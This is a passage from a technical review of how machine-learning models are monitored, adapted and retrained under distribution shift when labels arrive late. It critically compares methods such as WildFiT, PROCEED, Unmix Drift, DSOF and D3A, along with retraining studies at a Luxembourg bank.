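On the machine data, the trigger and the schedule performed almost equally well. On the container data, where the shifts hurt performance far more, the trigger was much better in three of the four tests. The result for the recurring shift is less clear, because the trigger made about 60 updates and a schedule with 60 updates had almost the same error. Well-timed updates therefore seem to matter most when shifts are large and updates are few.

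On the original container data, without artificial shifts, the trigger never fired and the error stayed at 0.031, whereas updating at every step cut it to 0.014. Miao and colleagues consider it appropriate not to update on stable data. But the model could have improved, and the trigger failed to detect this because the error was no higher than on the validation data. Their algorithm also trains on each step's outcomes before the next prediction, so unless steps are at least four minutes apart, it uses some outcomes before they would be available.

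Other recent studies give the trigger mixed support. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026) reports that a learned retraining policy beat a fixed schedule with the same number of updates when labels were late. In *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026) tested three input detectors, including the MMD, on batches of 50 Android malware files. With one type of neural network, average accuracy was 82% without retraining, 97% with retraining on every batch, and 95% when a clustering detector triggered retraining, which required about 58% fewer models. However, the labels were available immediately, and the researchers tuned the models on the test data and did not test a schedule with equally few updates.

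### Creating labelled examples for current conditions

WildFiT, a system for wildlife cameras, addresses the shortage of current labels more directly by creating new labelled images. Rastikerdar and colleagues (2024) observe in *In-Situ Fine-Tuning of Wildlife Models* that the background changes more often than the animals' appearance. The camera can photograph an empty scene at any time, and it stores a library of labelled animals cut out of older photographs. Pasting a zebra from the library into a current photograph of the empty scene gives a new image with a known label.

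The system works in four steps:

1. Look for changes in the background and in the mix of species that the model predicts.
2. If either has changed, create test images with current backgrounds and species frequencies.
3. Measure the model's accuracy on these images, and leave the model alone if its accuracy has not fallen below the level recorded after the last update.
4. Otherwise, fine-tune on newly created images before classifying more photographs.

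Step 3 addresses whether a shift is harmful, a question DA-MSDL leaves open. Over 37 days at one location, the system ran nearly 1,000 checks but only seven updates. Together, the checks used about as much energy as five updates.

The table shows average accuracy on three collections of photographs from locations that were not in the training data.

| Training method | Serengeti, first set | Serengeti, second set | Enonkishu |
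|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-labels | 55.4% | 58.3% | 39.3% |
| True labels for a few new photographs | 66.0% | 71.3% | 53.1% |
| Created images, one update | 79.8% | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| Created images, repeated updates | 91.6% | 88.9% | 76.2% |

Fine-tuning on generated images worked better than fine-tuning on a few photographs with true labels, because animals appear rarely and some species hardly at all, so the photographs could not cover every class. Repeated updates added another 10 to 14 percentage points of accuracy. The timing of the updates mattered much less. With the same number of updates and the same background images, checking for harm before updating was up to 1.5 points more accurate than following a fixed schedule.

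The method depends on knowing which part of the input can change without changing the label. A zebra photographed against dry grass is still a zebra, but a new ore blend may change the sinter's chemistry, so a plant cannot label today's readings with an old laboratory result. Even for the cameras, both the check and the update would miss a change in the animals themselves, such as a winter coat, because the library contains only their old appearance.

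### How much of the network to update

DA-MSDL updates more layers for larger shifts, starting from the output. This limits the damage from a false alarm, but the size of a shift doesn't reliably indicate which layers need to change. *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* (2022) found that the best layers to tune depend on the type of shift. For corrupted images, tuning only the early layers could work better than tuning the later ones or the whole network. A miscalibrated temperature sensor might also require changes to the early layers, but DA-MSDL freezes those layers when it detects a mild or moderate shift.

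Rastikerdar and colleagues also found that updating only the final layers gave 80.2% accuracy, compared with 89.5% for updating the whole network. They chose to update the final layers plus two small groups of parameters throughout the network, the biases and the batch normalisation parameters, which gave 86.9%. These figures come from training on suitable new images. With only old examples, a larger update could instead fit the old rule more closely.

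The grade could also take account of which inputs matter to the model. *Drift-Based Dataset Stability Benchmark* (2025) measures the shift sᵢ in each input separately and weights it by that input's importance wᵢ to the classifier:

S = Σ wᵢsᵢ

A large change in an unimportant sensor then has little effect on the score. The MMD was not useful for the classification tasks in that study. A weighted score can still miss changes in how inputs vary together, and the importances come from old labels.

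After an alarm, a system can also obtain new labels instead of training on old ones. In *Maintaining IoT Device Identification under Concept Drift via Budget-Aware Traffic Labeling* (2026), a detector flags unusual network traffic, and the system labels it and retrains the classifier on it together with the earlier data. This improved the classifier substantially, though not to the level of the study's upper-bound strategy. A sinter plant's laboratory could similarly analyse samples from flagged cycles first.

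## Adjusting a forecasting model to each new input

The systems in the previous section change a model only when a shift score crosses a threshold. A forecasting model can instead adjust its weights to every new input, without first checking for a shift. *Proactive Model Adaptation Against Concept Drift for Online Time Series Forecasting* (Zhao and Shen, 2025) introduces PROCEED, a method that does this to deal with a delay built into every forecast of more than one step.

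### The forecast horizon as a label delay

A model that forecasts the next H values of a series cannot learn its full error until H steps later. Suppose H is 3 and the time is hour 10:

| Forecast from hour | Hours it covers | Answers available at hour 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8, 9, 10 | all three |
| 8 | 9, 10, 11 | two |
| 9 | 10, 11, 12 | one |
| 10 | 11, 12, 13 | none |

When a model forecasts the next three hours, the newest forecast whose true values are all known is three hours old. In general, the label delay equals the forecast horizon of H steps.

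In forecasting, however, the newest inputs are the values that earlier forecasts tried to predict, whereas a lender's new applications do not reveal whether earlier borrowers repaid. At hour 10, for example, the model's input already includes the values for hours 8 to 10. If the series starts to behave differently, the inputs show it within a few steps, so an early update can use more information than in most late-label problems.

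### How earlier studies leaked future values

Several earlier studies ignored the delay. *Learning Fast and Slow for Online Time Series Forecasting* (2022) introduced FSNet, a convolutional network that adjusts its filters as it learns from new data. According to Zhao and Shen, the official code for FSNet and for a later method, OneNet, updates the model at each step on the forecast made one step earlier. With a three-hour forecast, the update at hour 10 uses the forecast for hours 10 to 12. Hours 11 and 12 are still in the future, and the researchers then test the model on hours 11 to 13. For a forecast of H steps, the training and test targets share H−1 values, or 23 out of 24 for a day-ahead hourly forecast.

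Lau, Shao and Yeung (2025), in *Fast and Slow Streams for Online Time Series Forecasting Without Information Leakage*, describe the same procedure but date each forecast later. In their version, the model trains only on values that have arrived, but each "forecast" covers H−1 steps that have already happened and only one new step. Under either description, the published errors understate the error of a real H-step forecast.

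Zhang and colleagues tested FSNet with and without a realistic delay in the arrival of answers. With a horizon of 1, consecutive forecasts don't overlap, and FSNet's squared error on hourly data from a power transformer was 0.47 in both tests. With a horizon of 48, the error was 0.85 without the realistic delay and 12.6 with it. Part of the increase may come from less frequent training, since they updated the model only once every 48 steps in the realistic test.

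Zhao and Shen kept the updates at every step. They compared the feasible update, which uses the newest complete example, with the infeasible one, using FSNet, OneNet and PatchTST (a Transformer forecaster) on five datasets with horizons of 24, 48 and 96 steps. They report that the feasible update gave 107% higher squared error on average. A plain average of the 45 gaps in their results is about 180%, so they probably averaged in another way. The gaps average nearly 380% for OneNet and about 50% for PatchTST, whose gap on electricity consumption was at most 3%.

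Zhao and Shen attribute the gap in error between feasible and infeasible updates to drift during the H steps, but leakage would produce a gap even without drift. Suppose a series is independent random noise with a fixed mean and a variance of 1, and the model forecasts each of the next three values as the average of its latest three-value training target. At hour 10, the feasible update averages hours 8 to 10, and its expected squared error on hours 11 to 13 is 1.33. The infeasible update averages hours 10 to 12, which includes test hours 11 and 12, and its expected squared error is 0.89. The feasible update's error is therefore 50% higher without any drift.

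In this example the effect shrinks to 8% at a horizon of 24. But real series have runs of high and low values, and a flexible network can learn about a coming run from the leaked answers. The 107% therefore reflects both the harm from drift and the benefit of having seen most of the test. Comparing updates on examples H and 2H steps old would measure drift more cleanly, because neither contains any of the answers.

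### How PROCEED adjusts the weights

Let Xₜ be the last L values of every series at time t, and Yₜ the H values that follow. At each step, PROCEED does the following:

1. Take one gradient step on the newest complete example, Xₜ₋ₕ with its answer Yₜ₋ₕ (the subscript h stands for the horizon, H). Call the resulting weights θ.
2. Summarise that example as a list of features, cₜ₋ₕ, and the current input as another list, cₜ. Two small networks compute the features for each series, and PROCEED averages them over all the series.
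3. Calculate the difference, δ = cₜ − cₜ₋ₕ.
4. Generate two lists of scaling factors, α and β, for each layer of the forecasting network.
5. Rescale the weights and make the forecast.
6. Discard the rescaled weights and return to θ.

Steps 4 and 5 use these formulas:

[α, β] = W₂ᵀ s(W₁ᵀδ + b) + 1

θ̂ᵢⱼ = αᵢ βⱼ θᵢⱼ

Here s is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the model learns W₁, W₂ and b during training. If α is (1.1, 0.9) and β is (1.0, 1.2), the four weights of a 2×2 layer are multiplied by 1.10, 1.32, 0.90 and 1.08.

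This keeps the generator small. A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has 262,144 weights but needs only 1,024 factors. By comparison, mapping 100 features directly to changes in a million weights would take 100 million parameters. However, using so few factors limits how the model can adapt. Multiplying the weights this way is equivalent to scaling the layer's inputs by α and its outputs by β, so PROCEED can strengthen or weaken patterns the network already detects but cannot easily add new ones.

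The old and new data compared in step 3 also differ less than they may seem to. The complete example covers the last L + H values, up to the present, and the current input is the last L of them. PROCEED therefore has no more information about the future than a model with a slightly longer input would have. Unlike an ordinary network, it makes its weights depend on recent data.

### Training on shuffled history

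The generator must learn which weight changes suit which shifts. Zhao and Shen train it on historical examples in random order. They treat the difference between one batch's average features and the features of each example in the next batch as a shift. For instance, a batch from winter followed by an example from summer gives a large artificial shift. They train the generator and the forecasting network together to reduce forecast error. In live use, the forecasting network keeps learning while the generator stays fixed.

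This approach assumes that future shifts resemble differences between pairs of old examples, even if the new conditions have no precedent. Zhao and Shen support the assumption with a two-dimensional map of the features from one dataset. Many later inputs lie far from any historical input, but far fewer later shifts lie far from the artificial ones. Such maps can distort distances, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

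A shift in the inputs must also require the same adjustment as it did in the past. Suppose a model predicts tomorrow's electricity load as w times today's. In the historical data, a rise of 10 units always marked the start of a climb, and the best w was then 1.1. The load now rises from 190 to 200, a level it has never reached. The inputs so far would be the same whether another climb has begun or a new factory has added a constant 10 units. In the first case, the adjusted forecast of 220 is right. In the second, the load will stay at 200, so the unadjusted forecast would have been exactly right and the adjusted one is 20 units too high.

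Zhao and Shen also prove that the adjustment can reduce the error, but their proof assumes that the adjusted weights are closer to the best ones. It also assumes that, near the best weights, changes of equal size in any direction alter the forecast by almost the same amount. The second assumption does not hold for large networks, because many changes to their weights barely affect the output. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether PROCEED helps.

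### Results by dataset and network

The experiments used five public datasets:

- ETTh2: hourly readings from a power transformer
- ETTm1: transformer readings every 15 minutes
- Weather: 21 measurements every ten minutes
- ECL: the hourly electricity use of 321 customers
- Traffic: hourly road occupancy at 862 sensors on San Francisco freeways

Zhao and Shen trained each network on the first 20% of the data, used the next 5% for validation, and tested on the rest. PROCEED reduced the average error by 21.9% compared with networks that never updated after their initial training. This figure averages reductions of 42.3% for a temporal convolutional network (TCN) and 10.3% and 12.9% for two Transformers, PatchTST and iTransformer.

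PROCEED's errors were also 10.9% lower on average than those of three other online methods. They were 12.5% lower than FSNet's, 13.6% lower than OneNet's and 6.7% lower than those of SOLID++, a forecasting version of matched replay that trains on complete examples whose inputs resemble the current one.

The next table shows how much PROCEED reduced the squared error, averaged over the three horizons, relative to no updates and to plain updates. The comparison with plain updates, which take one gradient step on the newest complete example and use no generator, is the more informative of the two.

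| Data | TCN: none | TCN: plain | PatchTST: none | PatchTST: plain | iTransformer: none | iTransformer: plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh2 | 3% | 8% | 21% | 8% | 20% | 6% |
| ETTm1 | 62% | 39% | 19% | 4% | 27% | 8% |
| Weather | 86% | 26% | 3% | 1% | 16% | 11% |
| ECL | 87% | 14% | 7% | 3% | 5% | 4% |
| Traffic | 27% | 10% | 8% | 7% | 6% | 4% |

With the two stronger networks, the generator improved on plain updates by roughly 5% to 7% on average. On the weather data with a horizon of 96, PatchTST had the same squared error with plain updates as with PROCEED. On ETTh2, at every horizon, the TCN did worse with plain updates than with no updates.

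The largest gains came from improving a poor model, the TCN. Without updates, its squared error on the electricity data was 58, against about 5 for the other two networks. PROCEED cut this to 7.4, still worse than PatchTST without updates. Some of the TCN's gain may also come from access to a longer history. Its input covers only 60 values, but at a horizon of 96 the generator draws on 156, while the Transformers' inputs already cover 512.

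Zhao and Shen also tested a version that generates the factors from the current input alone, without subtracting the older example. With iTransformer, its error was only 1.2% higher than the full method's, compared with 7.3% higher for plain updates. Most of the benefit came from tailoring the weights to the input, and estimating the shift added little. With PatchTST, the simplified version did slightly worse than plain updates, so estimating the shift mattered more.

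### Unmix Drift

PROCEED averages the features of all the series before it compares old and new, so opposite changes in two series can cancel out. Li, Liu and colleagues (2027), in *Unmix Drift*, a paper for a conference in February 2027, compare first and combine afterwards. Their method replaces steps 2 and 3 of PROCEED:

1. Reduce the features of all the series to K learned components, and calculate each component's share of the total for the complete example and for the current input.
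2. Subtract the old shares from the new ones.
3. Give more weight to components whose strength has changed more, relative to its old and new levels combined.
4. Add up the weighted differences to get the shift.

Except for the training, the rest works as in PROCEED, with scaling factors for each layer. After the initial training, Li and colleagues refine the three new parts one at a time on the validation data, so that each part learns from stable inputs.

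They use two components throughout. The two shares always add up to one, so if one rises by 0.3 the other falls by 0.3, and the changes cancel unless their weights differ. The method can therefore miss a large shift. Suppose, for a single feature, that one component doubles in strength from 1 to 2 while the other halves from 1 to 0.5. The shares move from 50:50 to 80:20, but the relative changes are equal, so the weights are equal and the calculated shift is zero. Exact cancellation is unlikely with many features, but the signal can still be weak when the shift is large.

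Li and colleagues tested the same three networks, five datasets and three horizons as Zhao and Shen. Unmix Drift had a lower squared error than PROCEED in 44 of the 45 settings, by 2.7% on average and by 12% at most. A method that relied on late or partial answers, without adjusting to the current input, had the lowest error in eight settings. Li and colleagues also tested a control version that had as many parameters as Unmix Drift but used PROCEED's kind of overall comparison. It did worse than Unmix Drift in all six settings they tried, so the gain does not come merely from a larger generator.

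The 44 wins are against Li and colleagues' rerun of PROCEED, which often did worse than the original. With PatchTST on ETTh2 at a horizon of 96, for example, PROCEED's squared error was 6.83 in the rerun and 5.56 in Zhao and Shen's paper. Rerunning a competing method under the same conditions is good practice, but Li and colleagues seem not to have done so for plain updates, FSNet, OneNet and SOLID++, whose figures match the earlier paper's to the last digit. Against PROCEED's original figures, Unmix Drift wins 28 of the 45 settings, but its squared error is about 1% higher on average, mainly because of the TCN on weather data. Unmix Drift is probably a modest improvement for iTransformer, where it wins 13 of 15 settings against the original figures, but not a clear improvement for PatchTST or the TCN.

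In three tests, both methods took 1.6 to 2.6 times as long per step as plain updates, but even the slowest case took only 54 milliseconds per step.

### Learning from partial answers

Instead of adjusting to the current input, a model can learn from answers as they arrive. At hour 10, one of the three answers to the forecast from hour 9 is available. DSOF, the method of Lau and colleagues, fills the gaps with pseudo-labels, here the model's newest forecasts for hours 11 and 12. It combines two kinds of update:

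- The slow stream trains on a random batch of recent examples with complete answers.
- The fast stream trains on the partly real target, giving less weight to more distant hours. It changes only a small extra network that corrects the main network's forecasts.

*Act Now* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar pair of updates, and the slow one can run on a separate processor. The fast update assumes that a newer forecast for a given hour is better than an older one, which is usually reasonable. But an hour after a day-ahead hourly forecast is made, only one of its 24 values has been observed, so the other 23 targets are the model's own newer forecasts.

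Lau and colleagues measured what each stream contributes. The table gives squared errors for four of their tests.

| Network and data | Horizon | No updates | Fast only | Slow only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLinear, ECL | 24 | 14.71 | 13.53 | 5.04 | 4.74 |
| PatchTST, ECL | 24 | 16.59 | 24.13 | 5.11 | 5.17 |
| PatchTST, ETTh2 | 24 | 5.21 | 4.26 | 2.02 | 1.93 |
| FSNet, Traffic | 24 | 0.761 | 0.667 | 0.364 | 0.366 |

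Nearly all of the improvement came from replaying complete answers, even though they were at least 24 steps old. The fast stream helped after some sudden changes, when the replayed examples still followed the old pattern, but it made forecasts less steady on regular cycles. Zhao and Shen likewise found that adding partial answers to their updates improved accuracy only slightly, while multiplying computing time or memory by up to 96 at the longest horizon.

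The choice of network again mattered more than the updates. On the electricity data, an iTransformer without updates had a squared error of 4.12 at a horizon of 24, lower than any of the seven networks achieved with DSOF. Adding DSOF to the iTransformer raised its error to 5.16. Liang and colleagues found a similar pattern with mobile-phone traffic in Milan. At a horizon of 24, their updates cut squared error by 56% for Informer, a weak model on these data, but by only 2% to 3% for the five best models. At a horizon of 48, the updates cut the error of those five models by 5% to 16%.

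Results also depend heavily on the set-up. On ETTh2 at a horizon of 24, Lau and colleagues report a squared error of 1.93 for PatchTST with DSOF and 5.21 for PatchTST without updates. Li and colleagues report 9.76 with DSOF and 2.88 without updates, which reverses the ranking. They say their baselines follow PROCEED's settings, which give PatchTST an input more than five times as long as in Lau and colleagues' tests. The longer input may explain why PatchTST without updates did better, but not why DSOF did so much worse.

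### Retraining when forecast errors rise

D3A, the method of Zhang and colleagues, updates the model continually but saves its largest updates for when errors rise. It compares the average of the last 16 losses, μ₁₆, with the average μ of all n losses since the last reset:

z = (μ₁₆ − μ)/(σ/√n)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the losses. If z exceeds a threshold, D3A retrains the whole model on the most recent examples and on noisy copies of older ones.

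The formula is too sensitive. An average of 16 independent losses varies by about σ/4, but the formula divides by σ/√n, where n is the number of losses on record. With 400 losses the divisor is σ/20, so an ordinary fluctuation looks five times as significant as it is. Consecutive losses also share most of their target hours, which makes false alarms even more likely.

The alarm also depends on labels that arrive late, but it may go off before H steps have passed. Forecasts made before a shift cover some of the hours after it, so the measured loss starts to rise almost immediately and keeps rising as the targets include more of those hours. An operator could react faster by scoring only the first hour of each forecast, which can be checked after an hour at any horizon, but this would miss shifts that affect only the more distant hours.

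With realistic delays, D3A cut the squared error by 32% for a TCN, 33% for FSNet and 22% for OneNet. D3A also retrains at fixed intervals when there has been no alarm, so, as with the sinter plant's system, it is unclear how much of the gain came from the alarm.

### When older data are a better guide

PROCEED and plain updates both focus on the newest complete example, but the most useful example may be older. Traffic on a Saturday resembles the previous Saturday more than Friday. Hong, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Multi-period Experts for Online Time Series Forecasting*, used the freeway data to compare PROCEED with a linear regression trained on four past examples, each a week apart. PROCEED was generally effective, but the regression had a lower error at some moments when traffic returned to a familiar weekly pattern.

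DynaME looks for the strongest cycles in recent data. For each cycle, it fits a small linear model to examples from one cycle back, two cycles back and so on. A gating network sets the weight of each model's forecast. If recent errors jump, the method relies more on a general forecaster, because past cycles are then a poor guide. *Lightweight Online Adaption for Time Series Foundation Model Forecasts* (2025) also blends forecasts. It leaves a large pretrained model unchanged and combines its forecasts with those of a linear model that needs little compute and keeps learning from new data.

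A weekly regression takes almost no effort to run, so it is a useful baseline for any of these methods, along with plain updates and a strong network with no updates.

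## Checking and retraining once labels arrive

Input tests and early updates rely on guesses about what the labels will be. When the labels arrive, an operator can measure how accurate the model was one delay period earlier, check whether an update made without labels helped, and decide whether to retrain.

The operator can judge an early update only if the system also stored what the unchanged model would have predicted. In the sinter example, a change of ore led the system to raise its prediction from 11 to 12, and the laboratory later reported 10. Without the stored 11, the operator could not tell that the update had made the prediction worse. Storing both predictions takes little space, and after a few hundred labels the operator will know whether early adaptation is worth keeping.

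### A safe update cycle

Retraining can also make a model worse, so a careful operator treats each new model as a candidate:

1. Keep the live model running.
2. Train a candidate on the labelled history.
3. Run the candidate on the same new inputs, without acting on its predictions.
4. When the labels for those inputs arrive, compare the two models case by case.
5. Replace the live model only if the candidate is clearly better, and keep the old one ready in case the new one disappoints.

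Running both models on every case saves a lot of time. Suppose the short-term lender's live model is right about 90% of loans and the candidate about 92%, and exactly one of them is right on 10% of loans. A one-sided test at the 5% level, with an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, needs about 1,540 loans. If the lender instead sent half its loans to each model, it would need about 5,060. At 100 loans a day, collecting them would take about 15 days instead of 51, and either test would then have to wait 30 days for the last labels.

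The lender could avoid the wait by keeping the newest 1,540 labelled loans out of training and comparing the models on them. But those loans are all at least 30 days old, so the model that does better on them may not be the better model today.

*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei et al., 2026) describes a controller that automates a similar cycle. The controller retrains the model only if a detector has raised an alarm, enough labels have arrived, and the live model has measurably worsened. If there are signs of drift but the other conditions aren't met, it alerts a person. Each new model goes through a two-stage "canary" trial, a limited release before full deployment. The controller uses the most recent labelled data for every comparison that needs labels, but it checks the newest data for corrupted inputs, so it can reverse an update trained on faulty data without waiting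 for labels.

Each policy's score was its number of correct predictions minus penalties for retraining, alerts and rollbacks, measured in prediction errors. Across 13 data streams, the controller did not score best overall. When the penalty for retraining equaled one error, removing the trial stage improved the score on 11 streams, probably because replacing a bad update carried such a small penalty. At higher penalties, the controller outscored alarm-triggered retraining, scheduled retraining and no retraining on four streams, each within a limited range of penalties. On the stream designed to show the value of rollback, where the inputs were temporarily corrupted, it scored lower than policies that simply retrained. A trial stage is therefore better justified as protection against a rare, severe failure than as a way to raise average accuracy.

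### A validation step with numbers

Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins*, tested such a step in simulation. A digital twin is a model of a physical system that stays synchronised with it through sensor data, in this case so that a controller can plan ahead. Their system keeps a live model and an idle copy. After an alarm, it does the following:

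1. Collect 100 new samples and fine-tune the idle model on them.
2. Collect 30 more samples and compute the difference in loss, dₜ = idle loss − live loss, for each.
3. Resample the 30 differences 10,000 times in blocks of three consecutive values, to allow for correlation between neighbours.
4. Replace the live model if its loss is significantly higher at the 5% level. Otherwise, collect more data and try again.
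5. After three failures in a row, the system can stop and call for a person.

In one run, the simulated system changed at step 200. The alarm came at step 207, and the new model took over at step 356. After a second change at step 1,500, the alarm came at step 1,513 and the replacement at step 1,663. The old model controlled the system for about 160 steps after each change, even though measurements arrived almost immediately. Delayed labels would have made both periods longer.

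Validation made little difference to average prediction accuracy. It helped most when the system fine-tuned the whole network. Without it, those updates sometimes led the controller to break its operating limits far more often. But two simpler methods that updated part of the model at every step generally tracked their targets better over the full run, because they did not have to wait.

The result differed in a simulation of metal 3D printing, where the system collected 300 samples for fine-tuning and 50 for validation. The melt pool's depth exceeded its upper limit 15.5% of the time with validated updates, 18% with updates at every step, and 46% with no updates. Updating at every step also made the temperature overshoot when a new layer began.

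The validation test is probably too lenient. In the first simulation, each loss covers a ten-step forecast, so neighbouring losses share nine of their ten target values, and blocks of three are too short to account for this overlap. In the printing simulation, forecasts cover 50 steps, so the 50 validation samples span only about two forecasts that do not overlap. Retesting adds to the problem, because even if each test had a 5% chance of passing a useless update, three independent attempts would have a 14% chance of passing at least one.

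### Schedules, alarms and error thresholds

An operator can retrain on a schedule, after an input alarm, or when the measured error rises. Late labels reduce the advantage of retraining after an input alarm instead of waiting for the error to rise. The short-term lender's input detector can fill its window 30 days before an error monitor does, but retraining then would use only labeled examples from before the shift. The lender can still use the early alarm to lend more cautiously or prepare a candidate model, but it can't learn the new relation between inputs and labels until labels from after the shift arrive.

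*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared scheduled retraining with two triggers based on errors. One trigger fires when the recent error rate exceeds a threshold. The other uses ADWIN, which detects significant differences between older and newer errors. Each policy could retrain 5, 10 or 20 times, and each new model took some time to train and deploy. The study covered 3,933 runs on synthetic data, network intrusions and loan defaults, with labels that arrived immediately.

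The retraining policy made no practical difference in any of 54 comparisons when the model also learned from every new example. When the model stayed fixed between retrainings, scheduled retraining beat retraining triggered by ADWIN or an error threshold after sudden and gradual shifts, by 9 to 16 percentage points on the synthetic data. The triggers did better only when old conditions kept returning. ADWIN tended to miss gradual shifts, and the error threshold used up most of its retrainings before the shift happened.

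That last failure was due more to the threshold than to error triggers in general. The normal error rate was 23.8%, and the trigger fired when the average of 200 errors exceeded 27%. With 200 independent predictions, chance alone moves that average by about 3 percentage points, so it would exceed the threshold about one time in seven even without a shift. A higher threshold or a longer window would have caused fewer unnecessary retrainings but slowed the response.

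The decision to retrain also depends on cost. If retraining costs as much as 200 wrong predictions and lowers the error rate by 2 percentage points, it recovers its cost after 10,000 loans, or 100 days, so it isn't worth doing if the new model will be out of date before then. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) therefore bases the decision on forecasts of how well the models will perform, as well as on their latest measured error.

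### Delays at a Luxembourg bank

Deployment checks can add to the delay caused by late labels. At the bank BGL BNP Paribas, labels take about 10 days to arrive, and a retrained model then needs 28 days of checks, so its newest training example is about 38 days old at deployment. In *On the Impact of Industrial Delays when Mitigating Distribution Drifts*, Simonetto, Cordy and colleagues at the University of Luxembourg measured how these delays affect retraining policies. They used 1,093,587 of the bank's transactions from 5.6 years and a random forest that classifies each one as accepted or refused. They also used 1.1 million loan records from LendingClub, an American lender.

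They scored the models with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which suits unbalanced classes. It is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guessing. At the bank, an MCC difference of 0.01 corresponds to about 3,000 transactions.

Before comparing triggers, they tested ways of tuning and retraining the model. With retraining every 20,000 transactions and no delays, tuning the forest's settings once before deployment raised the MCC from 0.568 to 0.589. Tuning again at every retraining didn't improve it further. Retraining every 20,000 transactions instead of every 400,000 raised the MCC by only 0.0045, so for this bank, tuning once helped more than retraining frequently.

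The table gives the MCC for different amounts of training history, averaged over seven retraining intervals, with and without the bank's two delays.

| Most recent examples used | Bank, no delays | Loans, no delays | Bank, with delays | Loans, with delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0.5737 | 0.2726 | 0.5723 | 0.2721 |
| 100,000 | 0.5819 | 0.2735 | 0.5804 | 0.2729 |
| 200,000 | 0.5867 | 0.2741 | 0.5849 | 0.2732 |
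| 400,000 | 0.5875 | 0.2732 | 0.5857 | 0.2726 |
| All | 0.5860 | 0.2733 | 0.5841 | 0.2730 |

Using all the data was slightly worse than using the best window, but at the bank a window that was too short was far worse. Cutting the window from 400,000 examples to 50,000 did about seven times as much harm as the delays did.

The researchers then compared scheduled retraining with three input detectors, seven error detectors and two detectors based on the model's uncertainty. They tuned each detector on the training period and looked for settings that no other setting beat on both accuracy and number of retrainings. With delayed labels, scheduled retraining was best when the model was retrained at most seven times over the whole period. Between seven and 22 retrainings, neither approach was clearly better. Above 22, error detectors matched the schedule's accuracy with fewer retrainings. HDDM-W,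 which compares weighted averages of recent errors, was more accurate with 32 retrainings than the best schedule was with 136. On the loan data, schedules and input detectors were best with few retrainings, and error detectors were best with more.

Delay changed which policies were best. Without delays, the top score at the bank was 0.5909, from an error detector called Page–Hinkley. With delays, it was 0.5871, from another detector, HDDM-W. The number of HDDM-W settings among the best trade-offs rose from two to 17, while one of the two versions of a third detector, KSWIN, lost its only place. Of the 17 HDDM-W settings, 16 stayed among the best when the researchers doubled the deployment delay without retuning, but only one did when they halved it. A team that shortens its approval process should therefore retune its detector.

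According to Simonetto and colleagues, ignoring delays overstates how well retraining limits performance loss, by up to 39.86% at the bank. This figure presumably compares the gains over a model that never retrains, since the two top scores differ by less than 1%.

They also tried a dataset for predicting whether electricity prices will rise or fall, with a new example every half hour. With the bank's delays, no policy beat keeping the original model, not even retraining every ten days. When labels took one day to arrive and deployment took nine, error detectors gave the best results for 12 or more retrainings. For fewer retrainings, keeping the original model was still best.

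The study's design leaves little room for an input detector's early warning to help. In the simulation, the model is retrained on examples up to the moment of the alarm, so retraining has to wait for their labels whichever kind of detector is used. That is reasonable if the purpose is to learn from new data, but it leaves out anything an operator could do before the labels arrive.

### Choosing what to retrain on

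The choice of training data can matter as much as the choice of when to retrain. *Concept Drift and Covariate Shift Detection Ensemble with Lagged Labels* (Xu and Klabjan, 2020) was an early attempt to handle both. Its ensemble tracks six signals for each batch. Two of them, the smoothed error rate and the size of the gradients, use late labels. The other four use only inputs and predictions: the model's uncertainty, the distance from the training data, an autoencoder's reconstruction error, and the likelihood under a density model.

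The late error rate can trigger retraining on its own, but otherwise at least three of the other five signals must agree. Each signal has a warning level and an alarm level, and the system retrains on the batches that arrived since the latest warnings began. This leaves out data from before the change, but if the alarm comes early, many of the newer batches won't have labels yet.

The researchers tested the ensemble on handwritten digits, gradually mixing in digits from a second collection. With fixed delays of 2, 4 and 10 batches, its accuracy after sudden shifts was 97.7%, 97.3% and 96.5%. Removing the late error rate, one of the ensemble's six signals, lowered accuracy by 2.8 points, twice as much as removing any other signal. But the late error rate alone gave 94.1%, against 97.6% for all six signals, so the early signals also helped. The study did not include scheduled retraining.

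Wang, Ge and Yamagishi (2025), in *Towards Data Drift Monitoring for Speech Deepfake Detection*, studied detectors of synthetic speech, which have to keep up with new speech generators. They measured how far the features of fake speech had moved from those in a reference set, and newer generators tended to produce larger distances. A larger distance does not necessarily mean worse detection, however. In one test, the distance rose for the newest generators although the largest detector still made no errors. The method also compares only fake recordings, so someone must first establish which recordings are fake.

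They then fine-tuned that detector on labelled speech and tested it on the newest group of generators. The table shows its equal error rate, the error at the threshold where it misses fakes as often as it rejects real speech. Before fine-tuning, the rate was 6.42%.

| Source of fake speech for fine-tuning | 0.5 hours | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest generators | 6.35% | 5.36% | 2.23% | 0.57% |
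| Previous group | 6.37% | 5.64% | 3.22% | 1.52% |

Half an hour of new speech barely reduced the errors, while eight hours removed nine-tenths of them. Eight hours of speech from the oldest generators lowered the error rate only to 3.99%. Slightly outdated labels were therefore still useful, but much older ones were a poor substitute for new labels.

### Sales that look like refusals

Some labels are wrong when they first arrive. An advertiser that wants to predict which clicks lead to a sale has to record something for people who have not bought yet, and the simplest choice is "no sale". Suppose 10% of clicks eventually lead to a sale, with exponentially distributed delays averaging five days. The share of clicks with a recorded sale after a days is

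0.10 × (1 − e^(−a/5))

After five days the observed conversion rate is 6.3%, so more than a third of the eventual buyers are still labeled as non-buyers. A model trained on these labels will predict too few sales, and an operator who compares this week's clicks with last month's will see a false decline in conversions.

For the overall rate, the correction is to divide by the share of sales that should have arrived by now: 6.3%/0.632 = 10%. For training, the operator can weight the examples instead. *MTL-MHOL* (2026) describes the standard method, feedback shift importance weighting, which dates from 2020. The weights are

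- for a recorded sale: 1 / P(recorded by now | sale)
- for no recorded sale: P(no sale ever | none recorded by now)

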